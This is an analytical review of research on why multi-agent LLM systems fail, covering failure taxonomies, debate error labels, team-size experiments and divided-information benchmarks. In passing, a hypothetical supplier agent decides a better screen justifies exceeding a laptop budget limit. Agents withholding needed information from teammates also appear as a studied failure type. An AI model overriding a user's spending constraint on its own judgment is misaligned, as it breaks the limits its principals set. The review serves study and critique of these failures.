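The first collection comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a paper presented at NeurIPS. Its list of 14 failure types is called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts built the list by reading 150 traces (complete records of runs) from five systems, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on the reading. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts started without a list of expected failures. They described what they saw, grouped the descriptions, and stopped when further reading turned up no new types.

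Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds, they labeled five traces separately, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or dropped types. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of labels on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure comes from a handful of traces and from people who had just spent hours settling the definitions together. A further test on two systems that had played no part in developing the list gave 0.79, which is a better guide to how well the definitions work on new material.

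OpenAI's o1 model labeled all 1,642 traces. On held-out traces, it agreed with human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The model found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people agreed with 83% of the failures it reported.

The traces cover seven systems, but 83% come from three: AG2 (formerly AutoGen), ChatDev, and MetaGPT, which, like ChatDev, simulates a software company. The models are now old, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plus two open models for coding. The paper's first drafts, from spring 2025, covered only about 150 to 200 runs, so percentages quoted from them differ from the ones below.

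### Repeated steps and lost history

The 14 published percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of all runs. A problem can therefore occur in almost every run and still have a modest share. For example, 96 of 100 runs of ChatDev with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B contained repeated steps, but repeated steps made up only a third of the labels. Cemri and colleagues published counts per run for the two open models, and the table shows these next to the overall shares.

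| Failure type | Share of all labels | ChatDev, Qwen (runs in 100) | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | 2 | 12 | 42 | 40 |
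| Information withholding | 0.85% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Agents lost their history in 70 runs, and 69 of those used CodeLlama, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Qwen ran in the same two systems on the same set of tasks and accounts for the other run. The problem therefore seems to depend much more on the model than on the use of multiple agents.

Two of these labels are easy to mistake for context dilution and communication redundancy. "Loss of conversation history" means that the context was unexpectedly cut and the agent went back to an earlier state of the conversation, whereas in dilution the text is still there. "Step repetition" means redoing finished work, which may involve no messages.

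Withholding is nearly the opposite of redundancy, since an agent fails to pass on something its teammates need. In one trace, an agent that handled phone functions didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly. Someone counting only the repeated logins would have seen too much activity, although the cause was a missing message.

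### The same labels in successful runs

Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT to find out which failure types matter. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 runs per system. If so, steps were repeated in 4 of 22 successful runs (18%) and 8 of 38 failed runs (21%), which is almost no difference.

They also conclude that withholding is a critical fault because it appears almost exclusively in failed runs, but the reported rates of 5.0% and 5.6% correspond to a single failed run in each system. The same is true of lost history and resets. These faults are plausibly serious, but two runs are too few to show it.

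In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) later used MAST to label 310 runs of a single agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. They tested the agent with three models. Kimi-K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps less often when it failed than when it succeeded, perhaps because it sometimes stopped too soon. Sebin and colleagues class repetition as benign because checking the same measurement twice can be the right thing to do if a service is still recovering.

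Sebin and colleagues class lost history as fatal. It occurred in 24% of the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, 7% of those with Kimi-K2 and none of those with Gemini 3 Flash, which was also by far the most accurate of the three. They report that GPT-OSS-120B forgets the alerts it was supposed to investigate as its trace gets longer. This is one of the more direct reports of something like dilution in labeled transcripts, and it involves no team. Because such problems can occur without a team, labeling only teams' transcripts can't show how much of a problem comes from teamwork.

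### What went wrong in 3,211 debates

Pitre and colleagues focused on debates. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, including medical exams, financial reports, ethics and coding. The debates typically had three, five or seven agents and at most five rounds. Of these runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers kept the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarized each failed debate and proposed three to eight tags for what had gone wrong, with evidence. Pitre and colleagues then used software and additional models to merge similar tags and sort them into six broad categories and a set of detailed labels. A debate can have several labels.

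Three annotators checked each debate in a random sample of 200. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fit one of the detailed labels. They then applied the labels. The automatic labels scored 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones when compared with the labels the annotators settled on, on a scale where 1 means no missed and no false labels. These scores are good, but they pool all the labels, so they mostly reflect the common ones.

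The label closest to communication redundancy, "low-signal contribution or non-participation", appears in 186 debates (5.8%). A random sample of 200 debates would contain only about 12 of them, too few to show how accurate the label is. The label also covers agents that repeat others, add little, abstain or write nothing, and Pitre and colleagues don't report how many of the 186 debates involved repetition.

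Poor information sharing is rarer still, appearing in 29 debates (0.9%). In many setups, every agent had the same material, so there was little to withhold. A separate label covers debates where roles or unequal access left agents without information or poorly coordinated. It applies to 393 debates (12%).

Failure to recover from an error is by far the most common category, at 94.9%. The figure is high partly by definition, because the category includes any group that fails to detect or repair a mistake, and a debate that ends with the wrong answer has nearly always done that. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. The last two columns of the table cover the six datasets without coding tasks, and Pitre and colleagues weighted the failures to match the mix of datasets among the successes.

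| Kind of error | All 3,211 failed debates | Failed, no coding | Successful, no coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus or decision | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | 53% | 53% | 14% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 45% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning or understanding the task | 43% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14% | 18% | 35% |

Failed and successful teams made reasoning errors equally often, but successful teams corrected more of them. Teams agreed too early, a problem in the consensus category, in 71% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones.

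The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The labeling model was instructed to explain the failure in failed debates, but for successful ones it listed errors without being given the outcome. This probably explains why communication errors, in the last row, are twice as common in successes. Most of them were minor, such as weak reasoning that nobody challenged, and a model instructed to explain a failure would tend to leave them out. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only the large gaps.

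### Why errors peak in round two

Faulty agreement increases in round two, when agents first read each other's answers. Reasoning mistakes become less common in that round, but the total number of errors peaks. Later rounds have fewer new errors, but more of these are failures to correct an earlier one.

Some of this pattern follows from the setup. Agents can't give in to their teammates in round one because they haven't heard from them yet, and debates that end early have no later rounds in which to go wrong. Still, an early peak fits badly with the idea that failures come from a long history, since there is hardly any history by round two.

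Not much context builds up in later rounds either. The prompt for those rounds follows the same leaner history rule, asking agents to review their own previous answer and reasoning, along with the other agents' answers, reasoning and stated confidence from the round before.

Debates that ended after one round reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. Agents tend to agree immediately on easy questions, so more of the longer debates are about hard questions, and the difference in accuracy does not establish that extra rounds cause errors.

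### Seven agents instead of three

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams of different sizes on the same questions. Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures overall. Reasoning errors became less common, but teams more often overrode a correct minority or failed to recover after an agent had abstained.

A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates with three agents and 2.5% of debates with seven. The share of debates in which a correct minority lost rose from 11.4% to 17.7%. A larger team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, which could explain some of that increase, but not why correct minorities prevailed less often.

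The larger teams also included different models. The basic team of three used Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the team of seven added four others, including GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of team size with that of team composition, although adding the larger models should, if anything, have helped.

Low-signal contributions appeared in 14.7% of the failed debates with seven agents and 4.4% of the other failed debates. More agents mean more chances for one of them to contribute nothing, but this would raise the share only from 4.4% to about 10%, even if all the other debates had just three agents. The average agent may therefore have contributed less in large teams. Alternatively, the rest of the gap may come from a difference in tasks, because Pitre and colleagues ran no seven-agent teams on coding or financial questions.

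Access to evidence had a much larger effect than team size. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting agents retrieve supporting text lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The retrieved text presumably made the prompts longer, but it contained information the agents needed.

### Why the labels may understate dilution

Suppose the laptop team submits its order for $26,100 and somebody labels the transcript with MAST. The obvious label is "disobeying the task specification". That label would fit a case of dilution, in which the supplier agent overlooked the limit among other messages, but it would also fit if the agent had never received the limit or had decided that a better screen was worth the money.

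Cemri and colleagues note that information can go missing because an agent withholds it, an agent ignores it or the context is badly managed. They made their failure types detailed partly to tell these causes apart. But some types with similar symptoms often occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and the researchers warn that an automatic labeler may confuse them. Context dilution could therefore account for some unknown part of the 11.8% for disobeyed specifications, the 7.4% for drifting off the task and the 1.9% for ignored input.

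The labeling model has to read the same long transcripts. It can easily miss that an action on line 12,000 violates a constraint on line 40, for the same reasons an agent might. If it often misses such violations, the labels would be least complete for the runs where dilution is most likely.

A different limitation of the debates is that they were short. Pitre and colleagues estimate that all 7,300 runs used 25 to 35 million input tokens. That is 3,400 to 4,800 tokens per run across all agents and rounds, and fewer than 1,000 per call on average. Single models handle neutral text of that length without much trouble, so these debates were very unlikely to show an effect of length.

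They also ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Pitre and colleagues note that their collection does not fully cover software teams, agents that work through shared files, or long tasks. Those are the settings where histories grow long enough for dilution to be a serious possibility.

A labeler can get closer to the cause of a failure by checking what was in the context. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, did this for single agents that diagnosed faults. They sorted the necessary evidence by whether it was never in the context, was in the context but ignored, or was used. Much of it had never been in the context and little had been ignored, so in that setting, at least, failing to find a fact was a bigger problem than failing to use it.

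### Why they may overstate redundancy

MAST counts repetition only if it was unnecessary, but a labeler has to guess whether it was. The formal definition of redundancy requires a comparison with a team that did without the message, and nobody reran these teams without the repeated steps. The successful runs suggest that many repetitions, and many errors in general, did no harm. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, which averaged 2.4 errors each.

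The 5.8% could also be too low for debates. The tagging instructions gave ten example tags, including premature consensus, ignored evidence and failed recovery, but not repetition. In 46.3% of debates, at least one answer was "unknown", a category that includes blank replies. Such answers meet the definition of a low-signal contribution, so the model evidently applied that label only when it classified the lack of content as a partial cause of the failure. The 5.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many messages were redundant.

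Labels of this kind also vary from one reading to the next. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 304 debates twice for premature consensus, with nearly identical definitions, and the two sets of labels agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that different models disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when given the same outputs and definitions. Comparing studies is even harder because Kim and colleagues use their own error categories, as does Silo-Bench, a test in which each agent holds part of the data.

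### From labels to causes

Neither collection varies context length while holding other factors fixed, so neither can show that a long context causes failures. Cemri and colleagues compared models and systems that differ in many ways at once. Pitre and colleagues varied team size, roles, hierarchy and access to tools, but not how much history agents received. However, an agent in a team of seven reads messages from six teammates per round, compared with two in a team of three. Failures did not rise significantly in the larger teams, which is weak evidence against a strong effect of added text at these lengths.

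Jha and colleagues tested whether the order in which an agent meets the evidence affects its accuracy. They changed the order of an investigation to follow the path from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information. Depending on the model, this increased the share of scenarios in which most runs were correct by 14% to 70%.

Cemri and colleagues also modified ChatDev, a team whose work originally passed through a fixed sequence of phases. They let the process repeat until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of cycles. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% (8 tasks) to 40.6% (13 tasks). The sample is small, but results improved even though the change probably made the conversations longer.

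## Does accuracy fall when a team grows on a fixed budget?

Accuracy falls on some tasks and rises on others, depending mostly on whether the work splits into parts that agents can do separately. The main evidence is an experiment that Kim and colleagues published in December 2025 and later revised. It is better evidence about how to organize a team than about how large to make it, and it gives little support to the idea that crowded contexts or repeated messages cause the drops in accuracy.

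### What the experiment compared

Kim and colleagues tested single agents and four kinds of team (independent, decentralized, centralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks in which an agent has to act, observe the result and adjust. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran only eight of the models on two of the benchmarks because Anthropic had already retired Claude Sonnet 3.7, which left 260 configurations in total.

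Every team had three workers, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid teams. The main experiment therefore compares one agent with teams of three or four, and a smaller test covers larger teams.

Coordination overhead is the percentage by which a team's turns exceed a single agent's. Message density is the number of messages between agents per turn. The redundancy rate is the similarity measure described earlier. These are the averages over all the benchmarks:

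| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Messages per turn | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Redundancy rate | – | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

All three kinds of team whose agents communicate scored within 1.4 points of the single agent. Independent teams scored almost ten points lower, but their agents send each other nothing, so teammates' messages can't have diluted their contexts. A likelier cause is the aggregator, which joins the answers without comparing them.

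### Financial analysis and planning

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The changes in this table are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
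| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes with examples from the transcripts. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, place six blocks of diorite in the grid and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third. But the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third job was necessary.

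In Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, one by one, and did not cover enough material. The centralized team gave one agent news and regulation, another filings, and a third business operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The redundancy in the planning example came from how the orchestrator divided the job, not from agents repeating each other's messages. Removing messages would not have fixed that division.

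*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) applies a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, to the same problem. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, N agents can finish at most

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one. If p is 80%, four agents can be at most 2.5 times as fast, and no team can be more than five times as fast. In tests where researchers assigned the parts in advance, tasks with mostly sequential steps gained almost no speed from extra agents. This explains why a planning team has little to gain, but not why it loses accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to messages that use up tokens the agents need for reasoning. This would be dilution only in the sense of a shortage of tokens.

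### Was the budget really fixed?

Kim and colleagues report giving all systems the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per run. If so, a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team had about 110, which would be a severe shortage.

Other figures in the study are inconsistent with equal budgets. Single agents had 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and hybrid teams had 13.6, although their success rates were almost the same. That implies hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents. By the same calculation, centralized and decentralized teams used about three times as many.

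The step limits were also unequal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task. A decentralized team had three agents that each took up to three steps in each of three rounds, for a limit of 27. The workers in a centralized team could take up to 45. Perhaps the researchers matched only some of the tokens, but the experiment doesn't look like a clean test of a fixed budget.

Part of the teams' gain on financial analysis may come from the extra work they were allowed to do. If teams could take more steps in total, a shortage of steps is less likely to explain their losses on planning, although each agent still had only a few steps before it had to report back.

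### The turn formula and the limit of three or four agents

Kim and colleagues fit a power law to the number of turns T in a system of n agents:

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724

It gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude from this growth that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

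The formula fits its data closely (R² = 0.974), but those data are averages for the five arrangements, which cover only three sizes: one, three and four agents. Teams of the same size also differed greatly, with independent teams of three taking 11.4 turns and decentralized teams of three taking 26.1. The researchers' own settings determined much of this difference, since decentralized teams apparently used nearly all of their 27 steps. The values for six and ten agents are extrapolations, which can fail badly. In the coding teams that Destefanis and Aste observed, the number of messages grew with roughly the square of team size at first but stopped growing between eight and sixteen agents.

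The proposed hard limit of three or four agents also conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own test of larger teams. They ran two models with one, three, five, seven and nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving up to seven agents and got worse with nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralized teams peaked earlier, and its centralized teams gained little beyond five agents. The best size evidently depends on the model and how the team is organized.

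### Errors of omission

The study's closest measure of context dilution is "context omission". An agent makes this error when it fails to refer to established information that it needs for the current step, such as when it orders laptops without regard to a limit it has read.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
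| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Coordination failure | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Teams with an orchestrator had 47% fewer omissions than the low end of the single-agent range and 66.8% fewer than the high end, which is the reduction Kim and colleagues report. Decentralized teams also had fewer omissions than single agents, even though their agents read each other's messages. These results contradict the simple claim that adding agents makes a system lose track of facts.

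It doesn't show that long contexts are harmless, though. An orchestrator that divides the work may give each worker less to read, and it can also check the results. In the laptop team, it could compare the final order with the finance agent's report and see that the order is over the limit. The lower omission rate could come from shorter contexts, checking, or both.

Although centralized teams made fewer omissions, they solved 46.3% of tasks overall, about the same as single agents. Either these omissions rarely decided the outcome, or other problems with coordination canceled the benefit.

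Outside this study, some larger teams seem to lose track of tasks. *DeliveryBench* (2025) tests models as couriers in a simulated city. Most models did best in pairs, and some got worse in teams of four. Larger teams exchanged more messages and requests for help, and agents sometimes accepted a request and then forgot to act on it. This forgetting resembles dilution, but the agents also had more obligations to manage.

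Kim and colleagues report much larger figures for errors overall, with independent teams amplifying them 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on transcript tokens, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than error rates. Judging by average success rates, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralized teams about as often as single agents.

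### Does redundancy lower success?

Kim and colleagues report that redundancy above 0.50 was associated with lower success (r = −0.136), and that the best value was about 0.41, the level in centralized teams. The correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation in success. The averages for the different arrangements don't show the pattern, since decentralized teams had both the highest redundancy and the highest success rate.

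Their regression, which predicts success from properties of the model, task and team, suggests the opposite. Redundancy became slightly more helpful as the number of agents increased (coefficient 0.024, p = 0.034). As an example, Kim and colleagues calculate a gain of about 5% for a team of four with a redundancy of 0.50. But they fitted the coefficient to standardized values and then multiplied it by raw ones, so the 5% is not meaningful. They warn against this kind of calculation when they discuss another coefficient.

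Another problem is that the redundancy rate covers both similar outputs and duplicated subtasks, so a single coefficient can't show which of them helps. Similar outputs might indicate that agents have confirmed a result, whereas duplicated subtasks use up part of the budget.

The regression found no significant effect of redundancy or message density on its own, but it probably couldn't have detected one, so this result is little evidence against the idea that redundant communication harms teams. Kim and colleagues assigned each of the five arrangements a single value for each coordination measure, including redundancy and message density, and applied these values to all six benchmarks. Five arrangements allow at most four independent comparisons, and the regression contains more than four coordination measures. If the regression used these constants, no statistical method could separate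 the measures' effects, including the apparent benefit of redundancy in larger teams.

### The supposed plateau in messages

Kim and colleagues also write that success levels off at about 0.39 messages per turn. They relate the success rate S to message density c with the formula

S = 0.73 + 0.28 ln(c)

This excludes single agents and independent teams, which send no messages, leaving only three kinds of team. A logarithmic curve also keeps rising as c increases, without reaching a plateau.

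The paper cites the hybrid teams as evidence that further messages add little, because they did no better than centralized teams despite much more overhead. But hybrid teams had a lower message density than centralized ones (0.24 instead of 0.39), so they can't lie beyond the plateau. The formula predicts a success rate of 33% at a density of 0.24, but the actual rate was 45.2%.

The three kinds of team sent about the same number of messages. Multiplying turns by messages per turn gives 10.7 per run for decentralized teams, 10.8 for centralized teams and 10.6 for hybrid teams. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a team sends more messages.

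### Which effects survive stricter statistics?

Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations aren't 260 independent pieces of evidence. When Kim and colleagues grouped the results by benchmark to correct for this, most of the effects they checked were no longer significant. A separate correction for testing 19 effects at once left three significant, and the benefit of redundancy in larger teams was not one of them.

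Kim and colleagues consider their most robust finding to be capability saturation, which means that a team is unlikely to help if a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They write that this finding survives both corrections, but the coefficient that survives both is the one for single-agent performance. That coefficient is positive, which shows only that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a fifth of the configurations are the single agents themselves.

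The saturation coefficient describes how the effect of adding agents changes with single-agent performance. It is negative, as the claim predicts, but not significant at the usual threshold under either correction (p = 0.105 with the results grouped by benchmark).

The 45% rule has some support from individual results. Kim and colleagues report that it was right for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give the same figure, 15 of 16, if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. If it is compared with their average, the rule is right in 13 cases.

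Chance also biases the results toward the rule. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so a single agent can easily score ten points too high by luck. A lucky score makes the model look more capable and its teams look worse by comparison. Still, some gaps are large. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% of the tasks alone and at most 55% in a team.

Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal scaling principle, in the journal version of their paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). That seems about right. The measures of coordination explain very little additional variation. A simple statistical model using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 37.3%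 for the full 20-parameter model.

### Newer models

Kim and colleagues repeated the web research benchmark with three newer models. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Their equation predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three models, but centralized or decentralized teams did best in every case.

### Keeping the length of the conversation constant

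Adding agents usually makes the conversation longer, so an experiment has to separate the effect of team size from the effect of conversation length. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* with teams of one to eight agents. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and each received the question and the whole conversation so far. The first agent then wrote the final answer. Total tokens grew with roughly the square of the number of agents, so the budget was not fixed.

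As the team grew, accuracy fell steadily for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but often rose and then fell for models with 70 or 72 billion. Li and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B, adding neutral filler so that every team had the same amount of text. Accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight.

They conclude that coordination, not long context, causes the decline. But the numbers are too small to be convincing. Each subject had 17 questions and each test ran three times, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51.

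The filler also controls only for length. Neutral text does little harm to models, as the single-model experiments showed, but conflicting statements can do a lot. An eight-agent conversation contains more real messages, and probably more competing answers, than a padded two-agent conversation. The result therefore weakens the claim that length alone causes the decline but doesn't rule out dilution by competing text.

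Repetition both hurt and helped in one of Li and colleagues' examples. On a philosophy question about Aristotle, teams of four or five Llama agents spent much of the discussion on apologies and praise, and some agents confused two similar Greek terms. With eight agents, so many repeated the correct answer that it outweighed the mistake.

### Thirty agents and fewer than two independent answers

If agents all give the same answer, a team of thirty provides little more evidence than one agent. Bertalanič and Fortuna express this as an effective team size,

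N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement. With thirty agents and a ρ of 0.85, the effective size is only 1.2.

Debates between copies of Qwen2.5-7B on a hard multiple-choice test produced about that result. But the copies, which all read the same question, already agreed almost completely before the debate began (ρ ≈ 0.97), so communication did not cause the redundancy.

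On hard arithmetic problems, communication did reduce the variety of the agents' answers. Agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 in the debates. With thirty agents, the effective size was about 1.8 in debate and about 6 when agents revised their answers alone. It was also about 6 when agents read text about unrelated problems, which suggests that their teammates' answers, not the extra text, reduced the variety.

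The loss of variety had little effect on accuracy. Debate raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems by 16.4 points, and having agents revise alone raised it by 18.2. Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend three to five agents that revise alone for easier questions, and about ten for harder ones. Mixing three model families raised the maximum effective size on the arithmetic problems from 1.8 to 2.9, more than adding copies of one model could.

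According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), several earlier studies also found that three or four agents were ideal for debate, although one reported steady gains up to 20. Another found modest gains up to 40 agents, mainly from voting without debate.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) finds that larger teams fall further behind their best member. Researchers compared teams of two, four and eight agents over four rounds of discussion, and the gap grew with team size even when the researchers told the team who the expert was. Some of this growth is expected, because the best of eight agents will usually score higher than the best of two, so the gap can widen even if the team's own accuracy doesn't fall.

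### The lowest token use per agent

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 in eight web development tasks. Tokens per agent fell until the team reached six agents in one task and about eight in the others, then rose. Total tokens rose throughout. They call the team size with the fewest tokens per agent the empirical optimum.

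Wu, Liang and Hu did not measure quality at different team sizes, so their results don't show that teams of eight produce the best software. The average number of tokens per agent can also fall when new agents do nothing useful. Suppose one agent needs 80,000 tokens to build a website, and an idle second agent adds 1,000. The average drops from 80,000 to 40,500, but the website is no better and costs more.

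More generally, suppose a job needs F tokens regardless of team size, each agent adds a tokens of its own, and communication adds b tokens times the square of the number of agents n. The average is then

F/n + a + bn

which is lowest when n is the square root of F/b. That point depends on how the fixed cost compares with the cost of communication, and not on how much the agents accomplish.

### One large team or several small ones

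*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares three ways to use the same number of agents: having them all work alone and keeping the best result, putting them all in one team, or dividing them into several teams and keeping the best team's result. In this study, where agents collaborated through a simple forum, several parallel teams did better than either alternative, and their advantage over agents working alone grew with the budget.

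The explanation is statistical. Agents that work alone produce many results, but these are worse on average than the single result of one large team. Several teams get some of the benefit of collaboration and still produce more than one result, so an unusually good one can be picked.

The evidence for very large teams is limited because researchers ran teams of more than ten on only four tasks, with one to five runs for each size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read, so reading grew less with team size than it would have with a full index. The approach also needs a reliable way to tell which team's result is best.

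A shared forum or memory can help the combined answer even after it stops helping individual agents. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents working on long research tasks shared their findings through a common hub. Each agent's own work stopped improving at about five agents, but the combined answer kept improving as the team grew, under every combination rule the researchers used. The agents still followed different paths, so each new agent could find something the others had missed.

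## What happens when many agents each hold part of the information?

Teams whose members hold different parts of the information usually do much worse than a single agent that has all of it. In most of the tests described so far, every agent had the whole question, so a designer could often remove messages with little effect on performance. When the information is divided, a team that doesn't communicate can succeed only by luck. Such teams still send useless messages, but they also fail because agents stop asking too early, keep facts to themselves, or miscalculate with the facts they receive.

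### How Silo-Bench divides the data

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. They sorted the tasks into three levels by how much communication the best method needs. At the first level, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. At the second level, agents mainly need something from their neighbors in a line, such as a running total. At the third level, any agent may need data from any other, for example to sort one long list.

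Agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files. They had up to 100 rounds and no assigned roles, and Liu and colleagues told them in the prompt that no single agent had enough information. Every agent had to submit an answer, and the success rates appear to be the average share of agents that answered correctly. The researchers tested three open-weight models and ran each combination of task, team size, protocol and model once, for a total of 1,620 runs.

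Finding the largest number in the whole dataset is a first-level task. Suppose five agents hold a thousand numbers each, and their largest are 412, 87, 905, 630 and 771. Each agent needs to share only its own largest number. If the first agent collects them, it receives four messages, finds that 905 is the largest and sends that number to the other four. This takes eight messages, or 2(N − 1) for N agents. If agents can broadcast, five broadcasts are enough, because every agent can then compare the numbers itself.

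DeepSeek-V3.1 had a 93% success rate on this task of finding the maximum. In a run with 20 agents, nearly all messages went to one agent, although nobody had appointed it to collect them. The same model succeeded only 6% of the time on a checksum task that also requires just one number from each agent. A single missing number or calculation error makes the checksum wrong, whereas the maximum is still right if any number except the largest is missing. A task's difficulty for a team therefore depends on more than how much communication it needs.

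### The cost relative to one agent

To measure what division costs, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to one agent. They define the relative coordination cost of a team of N agents as

1 − S_N/S_1

where S_N is the team's success rate and S_1 is the single agent's success rate on the same amount of data. The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent's success rate first, then the team's, and the cost in brackets.

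| Agents | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% (15%) | 90.0% → 62.0% (31%) | 80.0% → 41.0% (49%) |
| 5 | 93.3% → 65.0% (30%) | 70.0% → 47.0% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% (33%) | 73.3% → 22.0% (70%) | 60.0% → 9.0% (85%) |
| 20 | 63.3% → 48.0% (24%) | 36.7% → 14.0% (62%) | 43.3% → 7.0% (84%) |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% (46%) | 30.0% → 6.0% (80%) | 26.7% → 0.0% (100%) |
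| 100 | 20.0% → 10.0% (50%) | 13.3% → 5.0% (62%) | 10.0% → 0.0% (100%) |

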